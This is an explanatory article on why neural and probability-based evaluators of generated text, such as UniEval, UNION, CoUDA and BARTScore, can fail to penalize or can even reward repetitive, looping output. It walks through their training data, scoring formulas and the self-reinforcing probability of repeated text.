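# Why neural evaluators of generated text can miss repetition, and how far to trust their scores

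## Fluency, coherence, consistency and degenerate text

An automatic evaluator is a program that replaces human readers in scoring the quality of text written by a language model, called the candidate text. Older evaluators count the words that the candidate text shares with a reference answer written by a person. Neural evaluators pass the candidate text through a trained language model and turn the model's output into a score for a quality such as fluency or coherence. Many of them need no reference answer. Some neural evaluators also give high scores to text that repeats one sentence over and over, a fault any reader would notice within seconds, so it is unclear how far their scores can be trusted.

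### Why programs score text, and what they compare it with

Developers use automatic evaluators mainly because human evaluation is expensive. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) notes that researchers find human evaluation more convincing but often use automatic scores because of the cost. A developer who compares twenty versions of a summarizer on a thousand articles would need people to read twenty thousand summaries. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, to filter out poor training data, and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model towards whatever text scores well. A fault that the evaluator misses can do more damage in these uses than in a table of results.

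Evaluators differ in what they compare the candidate text with. To score a summary of a news article, for example, a reference-based evaluator needs a human-written summary of the same article (the reference) and measures how similar the two are. BLEU and ROUGE, the most popular, count overlapping word sequences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) found that almost all commonly used evaluators were reference-based. It also collects reasons to distrust them, including that a handful of references cannot cover all the good ways to write a text and that the comparison becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended.

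Reference-free evaluators do not use a human-written answer. Some use the source document instead. In one design, a question-answering model answers the same questions from the article and from the summary, and the evaluator checks whether the answers match. Other evaluators use only the candidate text. They commonly measure its perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better.

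Ito and colleagues write that comparing a text with its source works well for checking facts but is hard to apply to duplicated information or to a lack of coherence or fluency. If the source article supports a sentence, it supports every copy of that sentence equally well. An evaluator can penalize the copies only by examining the candidate text as a piece of writing, and whether it does so depends on which quality its designers meant it to measure.

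### The four dimensions in SummEval

A commonly used collection of human ratings gives these qualities their working definitions. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems and had five crowd workers and three experts rate every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Coherence* is the quality of all the sentences together. The summary should be well organized and should build from sentence to sentence, and a heap of related information does not qualify.
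- *Consistency* is factual agreement with the source. A consistent summary contains only statements that the source document entails.
- *Fluency* is the quality of individual sentences. They should have no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obvious mistakes of grammar.
- *Relevance* is the selection of important content. Judges had instructions to penalize redundancies and excess information.

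Suppose a summary repeats one grammatical sentence ten times, and the article entails that sentence. The summary is perfectly consistent, and a judge has no reason to lower its score under the definition of fluency. Coherence is less clear. A sensible judge would give a low score because the ten copies do not build on one another, but a lenient judge could argue that the text stays on topic. The definition of coherence does not mention repetition; only the definition of relevance does. A researcher who reported only fluency and consistency would have two excellent scores, both correct by definition, for a useless text.

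### What became of the redundancy question

Older guidelines did not have this gap. Fabbri and colleagues took their wording for coherence and fluency from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarizer evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized from 2001. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* lists five readability questions, one each on grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity, focus, and structure and coherence. Assessors scored each from 1 to 5. The non-redundancy question begins "There should be no unnecessary repetition in the summary", and its examples include whole repeated sentences, repeated facts, and a name used again where a pronoun would do.

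The separate marks showed differences that a single mark would have hidden. One system in 2006 came last of 35 on grammaticality, with an average of 1.38, but scored 4.50 for non-redundancy. Another came seventh on grammaticality, with 4.08, but was among the five lowest on non-redundancy, with 3.84.

At DUC 2007, NIST still asked about non-redundancy separately. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) succeeded DUC the following year, and Dang and Owczarzak's *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* describes a single mark for "overall readability", with non-redundancy as one of seven things for the assessor to note. Repetition could still lower the mark, but nobody could tell from the mark whether it had.

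Repetition may not have lowered the assessors' overall scores much. For the 2006 data, Dang fitted a regression that predicted each assessor's overall score for a summary from its content score and its five readability scores. The weight on non-redundancy was negative for six of the ten assessors and above 0.1 for only one. But most systems that year did well on non-redundancy, so the assessors had little repetition to penalize, and the regression cannot show how they would have scored a summary that kept repeating itself.

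SummEval then placed redundancy under relevance, so it counted towards how well a summary selects content rather than how readable it is. The guidelines never dropped redundancy entirely, though it had already lost its own score.

Human judges do not always penalize repetition under the criterion that the instructions specify. One summary in SummEval ends a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera" and repeats a phrase elsewhere. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, 5.0 for consistency and 4.3 for relevance. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the workers' lower consistency score to their mistaking the repetition for a factual problem. Fluency is a reasonable criterion for this fault because the extra words spoil the grammar of one sentence, whereas repeating a whole sentence does not affect the grammar.

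The averages over systems show the same pattern. Fabbri and colleagues compared the share of repeated two-word sequences in each system's summaries with the experts' ratings, using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.46 for relevance, −0.38 for coherence, −0.24 for fluency and −0.01 for consistency. With repeated three-word sequences, the correlation for fluency was only −0.02. These numbers are rough because they rest on 16 systems. They also provide little evidence about text that gets stuck in a loop, since none of the systems measured repeated more than about 9 percent of its two-word sequences. Still, human judges seem to penalize repetition mainly in their relevance and coherence ratings, so an evaluator that imitates their fluency or consistency ratings would learn little about it.

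Two papers can both report fluency but differ on whether repetition counts against it. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, read about 300 papers and found that definitions of the same quality vary and are often vague. For their own tests, they wrote several versions of each definition. Their detailed definition of fluency requires sentences to be "non-repetitive", while their simplified one requires only correct grammar and good writing.

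### Degenerate text and its forms

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) brought wide attention to degenerate text, which is output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. In the paper's best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, a method that looks for a highly probable continuation, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. Drawing words at random from the model's full range of options removed the loop but produced gibberish. The model's most probable text was among its worst, partly because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

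Current models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that the problem eased as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned in reasoning models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found loops in 21 percent of the structured outputs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in none of its prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found loops in 16 percent of structured outputs and 7 percent of prose.

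Repetition loops take several forms, and a check that catches one can miss another. The smallest repeating unit is a single word or token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) includes a passage in which a model starts to list the languages in a song and then writes "Portuguese" dozens of times. In other loops the unit is a phrase, like the name of the university above, or a whole sentence. Another passage from the same model consists almost entirely of "We're going to crash." Every copy of that sentence is grammatical, so a definition of fluency that applies to each sentence separately doesn't exclude this kind of loop.

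Some loops repeat the same content in different words. In a third passage from Welleck and colleagues, a basketball player joins the same all-star team on January 3, on February 3 and again on February 5. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) distinguish such text from word-for-word repetition and reserve the term "degenerate text" for it, a narrower use than the usual one. To provoke failures, they asked models for more facts than exist, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. Weaker models tended to repeat earlier answers verbatim. With more parameters, more training data or instruction tuning, models' failures shifted towards reworded or patterned text, and then towards invented facts.

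If that order holds generally, better models produce failures that are harder to detect by matching strings. Newer systems show some signs of this. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it. It also describes numbered lists that keep their layout while several entries have the same answer.

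### Counting repetition with rep-4

For verbatim repetition a simple count goes a long way. The measure rep-4 comes from Welleck and colleagues, who define it for sequences of any length n under the name seq-rep-n. For four-word sequences it is

rep-4 = 1 − (number of distinct four-word sequences ÷ number of all four-word sequences)

The value is 0 if no four-word sequence occurs twice, and it climbs towards 1 as the text repeats itself. Take a sentence of five different words, such as "Rain fell across northern Spain", and write it four times. That makes 20 words. A four-word sequence starts at every word except the last three, so there are 17 of them. The pattern comes round every five words, so only 5 of the 17 are distinct, and rep-4 is 1 − 5/17 = 0.71. (Many programs count tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, in place of words. The arithmetic is the same.)

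Ordinary prose has a rep-4 close to zero. Welleck and colleagues had a model continue Wikipedia passages for 100 words each, always choosing the most probable next word. The continuations had an average rep-4 of 0.442, against 0.006 for the human-written text. The "Portuguese" passage scored 0.744 and the "crash" passage 0.787. The basketball passage, in which the dates change, scored only 0.277.

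That last figure suggests that the count has limits. The longer the text, the less a given repetition raises the score. If a 20-word sentence occurs twice in a text of 300 words and nothing else repeats, 17 of the 297 sequences are repeats and rep-4 is about 0.06, though a reader would notice the second copy at once. Rep-4 also misses short stutters. "Caught on camera camera camera" contains no repeated four-word sequence, because a stuttered word has to occur five times in a row to produce one.

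Rep-4 also misses repetition that is reworded. This text makes the same point three times: "The council closed the bridge on Monday. On Monday the bridge closed. The closure of the bridge began on Monday." It has 20 words and 17 four-word sequences, as the example about rain does. All 17 are distinct, so rep-4 is 0.

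## How trained evaluators such as UniEval compute a score, and what they cannot see

A neural evaluator is more likely than rep-4 to catch reworded repetition, because its language model can recognize paraphrases. But its score will reliably drop only if the model receives the repeated sentences together and its training links repetition to low quality. UniEval, whose paper and code are public, does not fully meet either condition.

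### One question per dimension

*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model meant to score each of the four SummEval dimensions separately. The model is built on T5, a language model that takes in one text and produces another. For each dimension, the program combines a yes/no question with the candidate text and any other text the dimension needs, then passes the resulting string to the model.

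| Dimension | Question | What goes in with the question | How the score covers the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" | whole summary, source document | one score |
| Consistency | "Is this claim consistent with the document?" | one sentence, source document | average over sentences |
| Fluency | "Is this a fluent paragraph?" | one sentence | average over sentences |
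| Relevance | "Is this summary relevant to the reference?" | whole summary, human-written reference | one score |

The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the start of the answer. UniEval uses only two of these probabilities:

score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The score measures how probable "Yes" is relative to "No". A fluency score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that 96 percent of the text is fluent, and a text with one small fault can score as low as a text with many if the relative probabilities are the same for both.

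UniEval's scores on the separate questions can differ widely for the same text. One summary in the paper consists of three grammatical sentences about the footballer Harry Kane that have little to do with one another. UniEval gave it 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence. Expert ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 1.00 for fluency and 0.00 for coherence.

Relevance is the only dimension that needs a reference, and the code's instructions explain how to request only the other three. Anyone who uses UniEval without references therefore leaves out the one SummEval dimension whose definition covers redundancy.

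### Training on good and corrupted text

Zhong and colleagues could not afford as many human ratings as training requires, so they trained UniEval in two stages without any.

The first stage used 185,523 yes/no questions, most of them adapted from existing datasets. The largest group, 85,801 questions, asks whether one text follows from another or means the same thing. Another 60,000 ask whether a sentence is the true opening of a news article or comes from a different article. There are also 30,128 general reading questions, and 9,594 that ask whether a single sentence is linguistically acceptable.

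About 25,800 of the questions in the largest group ask whether two sentences, or two questions, are equivalent. They give the model much practice at recognizing when two sentences have the same content, the skill needed to catch reworded repetition. But the correct answer for an equivalent pair is "Yes", and no task in this stage treats saying the same thing twice as a fault.

In the second stage the model learned the four dimensions from 30,000 examples each, half of them good and half bad. According to the paper, the good examples are human-written reference summaries of news articles. The code that Zhong (2022) released uses the first three sentences of each article instead and keeps the reference summaries only as a disabled option. In both versions the good examples are human-written news prose. A program then turns good examples into bad ones by a different rule for each dimension:

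- For coherence, it finds a similar summary and uses one of its sentences to replace a sentence in the good summary.
- For consistency, it swaps a word for its opposite, changes a number, replaces a name or cuts part of a sentence.
- For fluency, it picks a short run of words and repeats it, deletes it or shuffles it.
- For relevance, it replaces several sentences with foreign ones. In the released code, all three sentences come from another article.

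Only the fluency rule involves repetition. One example of bad text in the paper contains "discovered at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College", and its correct answer is "No".

The fluency rule almost never repeats a whole sentence. The released code chooses among three operations with equal probability, so about 5,000 of the 15,000 bad fluency examples should contain a copied run of words. The length of the run follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five words, so a run of 15 words or more comes up about once in 4,400 draws, or about once in those 5,000 examples. Even that run would be a clean copy of a sentence only if it began and ended at the sentence's boundaries and landed between two other sentences, and the code picks both positions at random. A very short sentence could be copied whole by chance, but the model practically never trained on a text whose only fault was a repeated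 sentence.

The copied runs may not teach much about repetition either. Inserting a few copied words at a random place usually damages the grammar, so the model can learn to answer "No" based on the damage rather than the repetition. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant run can leave a sentence fluent, even though the example still counts as bad.

Zhong and colleagues trained the model on coherence first, then fluency, consistency and relevance. For each new dimension, they mixed in 20 percent of the examples from the earlier ones so the model would not forget them. They chose this method because training on all four at once had made the coherence scores worse. Forgetting is unlikely to explain a failure on coherence, since the final model agreed with human coherence ratings slightly better than a version trained on coherence alone.

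### Averaging over sentences ignores duplicates

To score fluency, the released code splits the summary into sentences, passes each one to the model separately, and takes the mean. If f(s) is the score of a sentence s, a summary with m sentences gets

fluency = [f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₘ)] ÷ m

If a summary's three sentences score a, b and c, the summary scores (a + b + c)/3. If every sentence appears twice, the model receives the same string for each copy and gives it the same score, so the summary scores (2a + 2b + 2c)/6, which equals (a + b + c)/3. Similarly, five copies of one sentence that scores 0.96 average 0.96.

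The two averages are equal whatever f is. A larger model, better training data or a perfect judge of individual sentences would change only the values of a, b and c. The code splits the text and f scores each sentence separately, so the score cannot depend on whether a sentence has occurred before. For the same reason, shuffling the sentences does not change the fluency score.

Repeating only some of the sentences can raise the fluency score. For example, if a summary's three sentences score 0.96, 0.90 and 0.60, their mean is 0.82. If the first sentence occurs five times, the mean becomes (5 × 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.60)/7 = 0.90. In general, adding one more copy of a sentence with score x to a text of m sentences changes the mean by (x − mean)/(m + 1). Repeating any sentence that scores above the mean therefore raises the fluency score, which gets closer to x with each repetition.

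This argument applies only to copies that the code separates. A stutter such as "camera camera camera", or a loop without full stops, stays inside one sentence, where the repetition can affect the model's score. Reworded copies may get slightly different scores, but the model still scores each one separately.

UniEval's fluency scorer is also trained on longer passages than it scores. The fluency examples in the released code are three sentences long, and a run of words copied from one sentence can land in another. The model might have learned something from this about phrases that recur across sentences, but it cannot apply it when it receives one sentence at a time. Splitting the text is a design choice. In UniEval's dialogue version, the code scores naturalness, the closest counterpart to fluency, on the whole reply at once.

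Consistency uses the same average, but a high score for duplicates is correct here because consistency measures only whether the source supports the text. However, averaging means that repetition can dilute an error. A summary with one supported sentence at 0.90 and one false sentence at 0.10 scores 0.50. With four copies of the supported sentence, it scores 0.74, although the false sentence is still there.

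Repetition can directly raise engagingness, one of UniEval's dialogue scores. Engagingness represents the total amount of interesting fact in a reply, so the code adds up the sentence scores instead of averaging them. One example included with the code, a two-sentence reply about the "hamburger button" on websites, scores 1.75. Writing that reply twice would double the score to 3.50, because the code scores each sentence separately, with the same conversation and background fact. The default overall score is the mean of five dimensions, so the repetition would add 0.35 to it, before counting any drop in the other four.

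### Coherence needs a different explanation

This arithmetic does not apply to coherence. The code passes the whole summary to the model at once, so five copies of a sentence are all in the same input. If the coherence score stays high, as it does in some of the tests and real cases reported later, something other than averaging must be the cause.

The training examples are the most likely reason the model misses repetition. Every incoherent example contains a sentence from a different article, so the model can answer correctly by checking whether each sentence fits with the others. A repeated sentence always fits with its copies, so text that loops passes this check completely.

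Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one dimension each, and one result fits this explanation. The version trained only on coherence examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.546 with human ratings of coherence, where 1 would mean the same ranking as the human judges. The version trained only on relevance examples reached 0.543 on the same ratings. The relevance examples are an exaggerated form of the coherence examples, with more foreign sentences, so both versions may mostly measure whether the sentences share a subject. But human judges may tend to rate the same summaries highly on both qualities, which would produce similar correlations whatever the models had learned.

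UniEval may still give a looped text a low coherence score, even though the bad examples in its coherence training contain no repetition. The good examples contain no loops either, so a looped text is unlike anything in that training. The model may also apply some of what it learned from the copied runs in the fluency examples, since it uses one set of weights for all four questions. Perturbation tests can show how strong these influences are, which the training recipe cannot, by comparing a text's score with and without the copies.

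Another possible explanation is that the repetition is cut off before it reaches the model. UniEval accepts at most 1,024 tokens and drops the rest. However, the code puts the summary before the document, so a long article loses its end while a summary of ordinary length stays complete. If the summary repeats itself for several thousand tokens, the copies fill the input and none of the document is included.

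Losing the source document seems to matter little for coherence scores. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who introduce a rival evaluator in *CoUDA*, ran UniEval on the SummEval summaries with the source document and with an empty string in its place. The average Spearman correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.575 with the document and 0.567 without it. The length limit can hide repetition only when a long text begins normally and starts to loop after the first thousand tokens or so. That could happen with a long report or a reasoning model's output, but is unlikely with a news summary.

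UniEval's training for relevance has the same gap as its training for coherence. The model receives the whole summary, but the bad examples contain sentences from other texts and no redundant ones. Only the fluency training examples include repeated text, and the method for scoring fluency prevents the model from comparing one sentence with another.

### UNION and repeated sentences

Guan and Huang (2020) deliberately included repeated sentences when they trained *UNION*, another evaluator, which scores short stories. They trained it on top of BERT, an earlier language model that converts text into vectors. UNION needs no reference and takes in the whole story without splitting it into sentences. It outputs the probability that the story is an intact human-written one and not a corrupted one.

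Guan and Huang had annotators mark the faults in 381 bad machine-written stories, and 44 percent had repeated plots. Guan and Huang then imitated the faults with four kinds of corruption: repeating text, replacing keywords or sentences, reordering sentences, and adding or removing words such as "not". The repetition rule either repeats a run of one to four words within a sentence or replaces a whole sentence with a copy of the one before it. Replacing the sentence keeps the number of sentences the same. Otherwise, the model could have learned to recognize corrupted stories by their length.

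Repetition is the rarest of the four kinds of corruption. Half of the corrupted stories have only one kind, and repetition is chosen for a tenth of those, so it is the only fault in 5 percent of the corrupted stories. The other half combine two, three or all four kinds. The published sampling probabilities imply that about 29 percent of all corrupted stories contain some repetition.

To find out what each kind of corruption contributed, Guan and Huang retrained UNION with one kind removed at a time. They compared the scores with human judgements on sets of stories with particular faults. On the repetition set, which had 24 repetitive stories and 19 reasonable ones, the full version of UNION reached a Pearson correlation of 0.694 with the human scores. The version trained without the repetition corruption reached 0.474.

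This experiment comes close to testing the gap in UniEval's training. The version without repetition examples still trained on foreign sentences, shuffled sentences and altered negations, but these did not make up for the missing examples. Removing any of the other three corruptions barely changed the result on repetitive stories, with correlations between 0.655 and 0.703. Removing the repetition examples did not hurt results on stories with poor coherence, where that version did slightly better than the full one (0.531 against 0.514).

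The model trained without repetition examples still reached a correlation of 0.474, so it kept some ability to judge these stories. Some of that correlation may come from other faults in the same stories, since most of the bad stories that the annotators examined had more than one. The set contains only 43 stories, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But each of the other corruptions also mattered most either for a fault it resembles or for stories with several faults, so the drop for repetition is less likely to be due to chance.

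UNION was also trained to restore the original story from a corrupted one. Given "we had a great time. we had a great time.", it kept the first sentence and replaced most of the second with full stops. The model evidently detects when a sentence repeats the previous one verbatim, although it cannot write a proper replacement.

### CoUDA and adjacent sentences

CoUDA, the evaluator from Zhu and colleagues, measures only coherence. Its training data contain two kinds of incoherent text. In 5,000 examples, the sentences of a good text are in random order. In another 10,889, a language model has replaced one sentence with its own.

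The second kind of bad example is meant to be harder to detect than the sentences UniEval takes from other texts. Zhu and colleagues trained a generator to fill in a missing sentence, then gave it only the text before the gap or only the text after it. The sentence it writes tends to fit the side it was given and clash with the other. When they gave the generator both sides, its sentences fitted so well that they were less useful as bad examples, and the trained evaluator's correlation with human ratings fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

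No step in this procedure deliberately repeats a sentence, but some repetition may get in by accident. One example in the paper is a text about three cities that want to host the Winter Olympics. PEGASUS, the summarization model from which Zhu and colleagues built their generator, filled the gap in the text with an exact copy of the sentence before it. Their own generator, which had access to the text on both sides of the gap, wrote that the three cities had submitted bids, which mostly restates the neighboring sentences. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of the final examples contain such restatements.

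CoUDA uses UniEval to filter its generated examples, discarding any with a coherence score below 0.5 as too easy. If UniEval scores repetitive text too highly, repetitive examples would pass this filter and be labeled incoherent, and CoUDA would learn to give low scores to texts that UniEval accepts. This benefit would be accidental and would depend on the generator producing enough repetition.

CoUDA's scoring method also differs from UniEval's. Half of the score comes from the whole text, and the other half is the average score of all pairs of adjacent sentences. If a text is one sentence written five times, the model sees two copies of that sentence in every pair. Better training could teach it to give such pairs a low score, which is impossible when it receives each sentence alone.

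Adjacent sentence pairs are much less useful for detecting repetition when the loop is longer than one sentence. In the text A B C A B C A B C, the pairs are AB, BC and CA, so no pair contains two copies of the same sentence. Only CA is absent from a single A B C. If C leads smoothly back to A, the average over pairs hardly changes, however many times the passage repeats. The other half of the score would then have to detect the loop, but the model that produces it was not deliberately trained on loops.

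Length is another difficulty, because CoUDA was trained on texts of two to five sentences. Zhu and colleagues found that its scores agreed best with human ratings on summaries of up to five sentences and agreed less on longer ones. Five copies of a sentence would fall within the training range, but most loops that cause trouble in practice are much longer.

### What this kind of training can generalize to

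Training on corrupted text rewards a model for distinguishing good examples from bad ones by any cue that works. If no example repeats a sentence, two models can give the same answers throughout training but opposite answers on text that repeats itself. Which model training produces depends on what the underlying language model had already learned and on the other tasks it was trained on. High accuracy on the corrupted examples doesn't show which one it produced. Ito and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that artificial labels of this kind are likely to differ from real evaluations.

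Research on coherence models offers some evidence of how well the training transfers to other tasks. For years, the usual task for these models was to tell an original text from a copy with its sentences shuffled. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) tested such models on more realistic tasks, including judging machine translations and summaries, and concluded that performance on the shuffling task was a poor guide to performance on these. The models did badly at choosing the next utterance in a conversation, even after retraining for it. Most of them improved on machine translation after training on translation data, which suggests that the original training examples were at least part of the problem.

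*Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021) reports that a model trained on more and harder bad examples did better on a wide range of independent tests, including some on machine-generated text. According to Zhu and colleagues, these bad examples were still shuffled texts. Harder shuffles teach a model more about sentence order, but a text made of identical sentences has no wrong order.

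Training an evaluator on examples of repetition also has limits. UNION learned from stories in which a sentence occurs twice. A story with ten copies extends that pattern, so a high score would be surprising. Reworded repetition is less like the training examples, because UNION's repetition rule makes only verbatim copies, but a model that handles paraphrase may still recognize it. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that most of the evaluators they tested could recognize a story in which a paraphrase repeats an earlier sentence.

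A change in the type of text is harder for trained evaluators to handle. Guan and Huang trained UNION on one collection of stories and applied it to another. One collection has five-sentence stories of about 50 words, and the other has stories cut to about 200 words. On the short stories, the Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.369 after training on similar stories and 0.199 after training on the longer ones. On the longer stories, it was 0.366 after training on similar stories and 0.287 after training on the short ones. These figures cover every kind of fault, so they do not show how much of UNION's ability to recognize repetition survived. OpenMEVA likewise found that trained evaluators had difficulty with stories from unfamiliar models and collections.

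A developer could add whole-sentence copies to UniEval's coherence training examples without changing the rest of its design. UNION's results suggest this would help, at least for texts similar to those in the training data. The added examples would not improve the fluency score as long as the code still scores each sentence separately and averages the results.

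## Why scores based on probability rise when text repeats

UniEval, UNION and CoUDA learn from examples of good and bad text. Other evaluators, without such training, measure the probability a language model assigns to the candidate text and treat high probability as a sign of quality. Repetition usually raises these scores because copies are easier for a language model to predict than ordinary text.

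### Perplexity, masked perplexity and BARTScore

A language model gives every token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, and its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text y with N tokens,

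perplexity(y) = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Researchers also use this formula to compare language models, which is easy to confuse with using it to evaluate generated text. To compare models, they compute each model's perplexity on the same human-written text, so a model can get a lower value only by predicting that text better. When they evaluate generated text, they score different texts with the same model, and a text can get a lower value just by being easy to predict.

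A model can have low perplexity on human text and still write badly. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on human text was 18.0, but when it continued passages by always choosing the most probable token, the continuations had a rep-4 of 51 percent. They then changed the training objective so that it also lowered the probability of recently used tokens. Perplexity on human text rose slightly to 18.7, while rep-4 fell to 0.8 percent.

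Some language models, such as RoBERTa, predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, compute a masked perplexity for these models by hiding one token at a time:

masked perplexity(y) = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | all other tokens of y) ]

Hiding a token in one copy of a phrase leaves the other copies visible, so the model can use them to predict the hidden token. Even the original phrase becomes easier to predict, because the model can also use the copies that follow it.

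Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use BART, which generates one text from another, as T5 does. The score for a text y with m tokens, given an input text x, is

BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so a score closer to zero is better. The evaluator has four versions, which differ in what serves as x and what serves as y:

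| Version | Input text x | Text y whose tokens count |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | source document | candidate text |
| Precision | human-written reference | candidate text |
| Recall | candidate text | human-written reference |
| F score | average of precision and recall | both, in turn |

Yuan and colleagues use the faithfulness version for coherence and fluency. It needs no reference, but it averages over all the candidate text's tokens, including any repeated ones. The recall version takes the candidate text as input and averages over only the reference's tokens, so predictable copies in the candidate cannot raise the average directly.

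Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring very common words and giving rare words more weight, but no scheme did better than equal weights. Weighting by rarity would not stop repetition from raising the score, because a word gets the same weight each time it is repeated.

### Each copy makes the next one more probable

These scores depend only on the probabilities the scoring model gives to the tokens in the finished text, not on why the generator fell into a loop. Several experiments have measured those probabilities by giving a model repetitive text.

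Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then gave it sentences repeated 100 times. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of tokens were more probable than at their first occurrence. The average probability rose with further copies until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even when the repeated text was a string of random tokens, although real sentences reached high probabilities after fewer copies.

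Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang gave up to 200 copies of a sentence to 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. From the first repetition onward, the median token had a probability above 0.95 in every model, which means a surprisal below about 0.05 nats. After 200 copies, the median probability ranged from about 0.998 to almost exactly 1 across the models. But some tokens stayed harder to predict. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions before every token in half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9. The average surprisal in an early copy can therefore be well above the median.

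The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple" into a conversation where it had not occurred, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current tokens and make whatever followed them more probable. Individual neurons also contribute. According to the review *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), those in the middle layers tend to detect repeated patterns and those in the top layers promote copying, often by amplifying the signal from induction heads.

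More than one mechanism seems to make repeated text more probable. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, produce the same loops in two ways. In one condition, the model fell into a loop by itself after a human-written opening. In the other, the prompt already contained the sequence twice. The probability of the repeated tokens started high in the first condition and much lower in the second, but it rose in both and ended high. Two of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, contributed to both kinds of loop, while others contributed to only one. The surprisal of the first copy therefore probably varies with the text, but later copies have low surprisal either way.

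Some generators repeat themselves for a different reason. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that refine a whole text over many steps. These models repeat themselves when each step receives the model's previous estimate as input, and a model trained without this feedback produces almost no repetition. An ordinary scoring model would probably still assign the repeated text a high probability, because it can copy from the earlier text.

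All this evidence concerns verbatim repetition. Rewording should reduce the effect, since the next word is no longer the one that followed last time. But a paraphrase repeats names and topic words, so it may still be easier to predict than new content.

### What the training data contribute

Consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02 percent of the articles on which Xu and colleagues trained their model, so the model must have learned to copy by training on milder repetition, such as a name that recurs throughout an article.

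Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how much this ordinary repetition matters. They sorted the documents in each of five text collections by their share of repeated two-word sequences, split each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text. This correlation alone could be misleading, because repetitive documents may differ from the rest in other ways too.

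A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the documents the same. During training, Li and colleagues hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention 60 percent of the time, so it could rely less on copying. On Wikipedia text, the average rep-4 of the model's continuations fell from 32.6 to 2.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it to only 22.7 percent.

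The change also raised the model's perplexity on human text from 22.0 to 28.3, so copying evidently helps a model predict ordinary writing. When Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of topic words from a normal GPT-2 model, those words became noticeably less probable, while grammatical words and set expressions were hardly affected. A scoring model that could not copy would therefore give lower scores to loops, but also to legitimate repetition of names and terms.

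Researchers disagree about whether the training data are the root cause of loops. Jiang and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which lowers the probability of every wrong token without singling out those that would wrongly repeat earlier text. Their result supports this, since a new objective nearly eliminated loops without changing the data. Li and colleagues reply that such methods work because they penalize repeated words. To test this, they took a method that penalizes all words already in the context and restricted it to repeated ones, which make up 19 percent of the training words. Without any penalty, rep-4 was 32.6 percent. The full method reduced it to 4.4 percent and the restricted version to 6.9 percent. But penalizing an equally large random selection of words reduced it to 10.9 percent, so most of the improvement did not require singling out repeated words.

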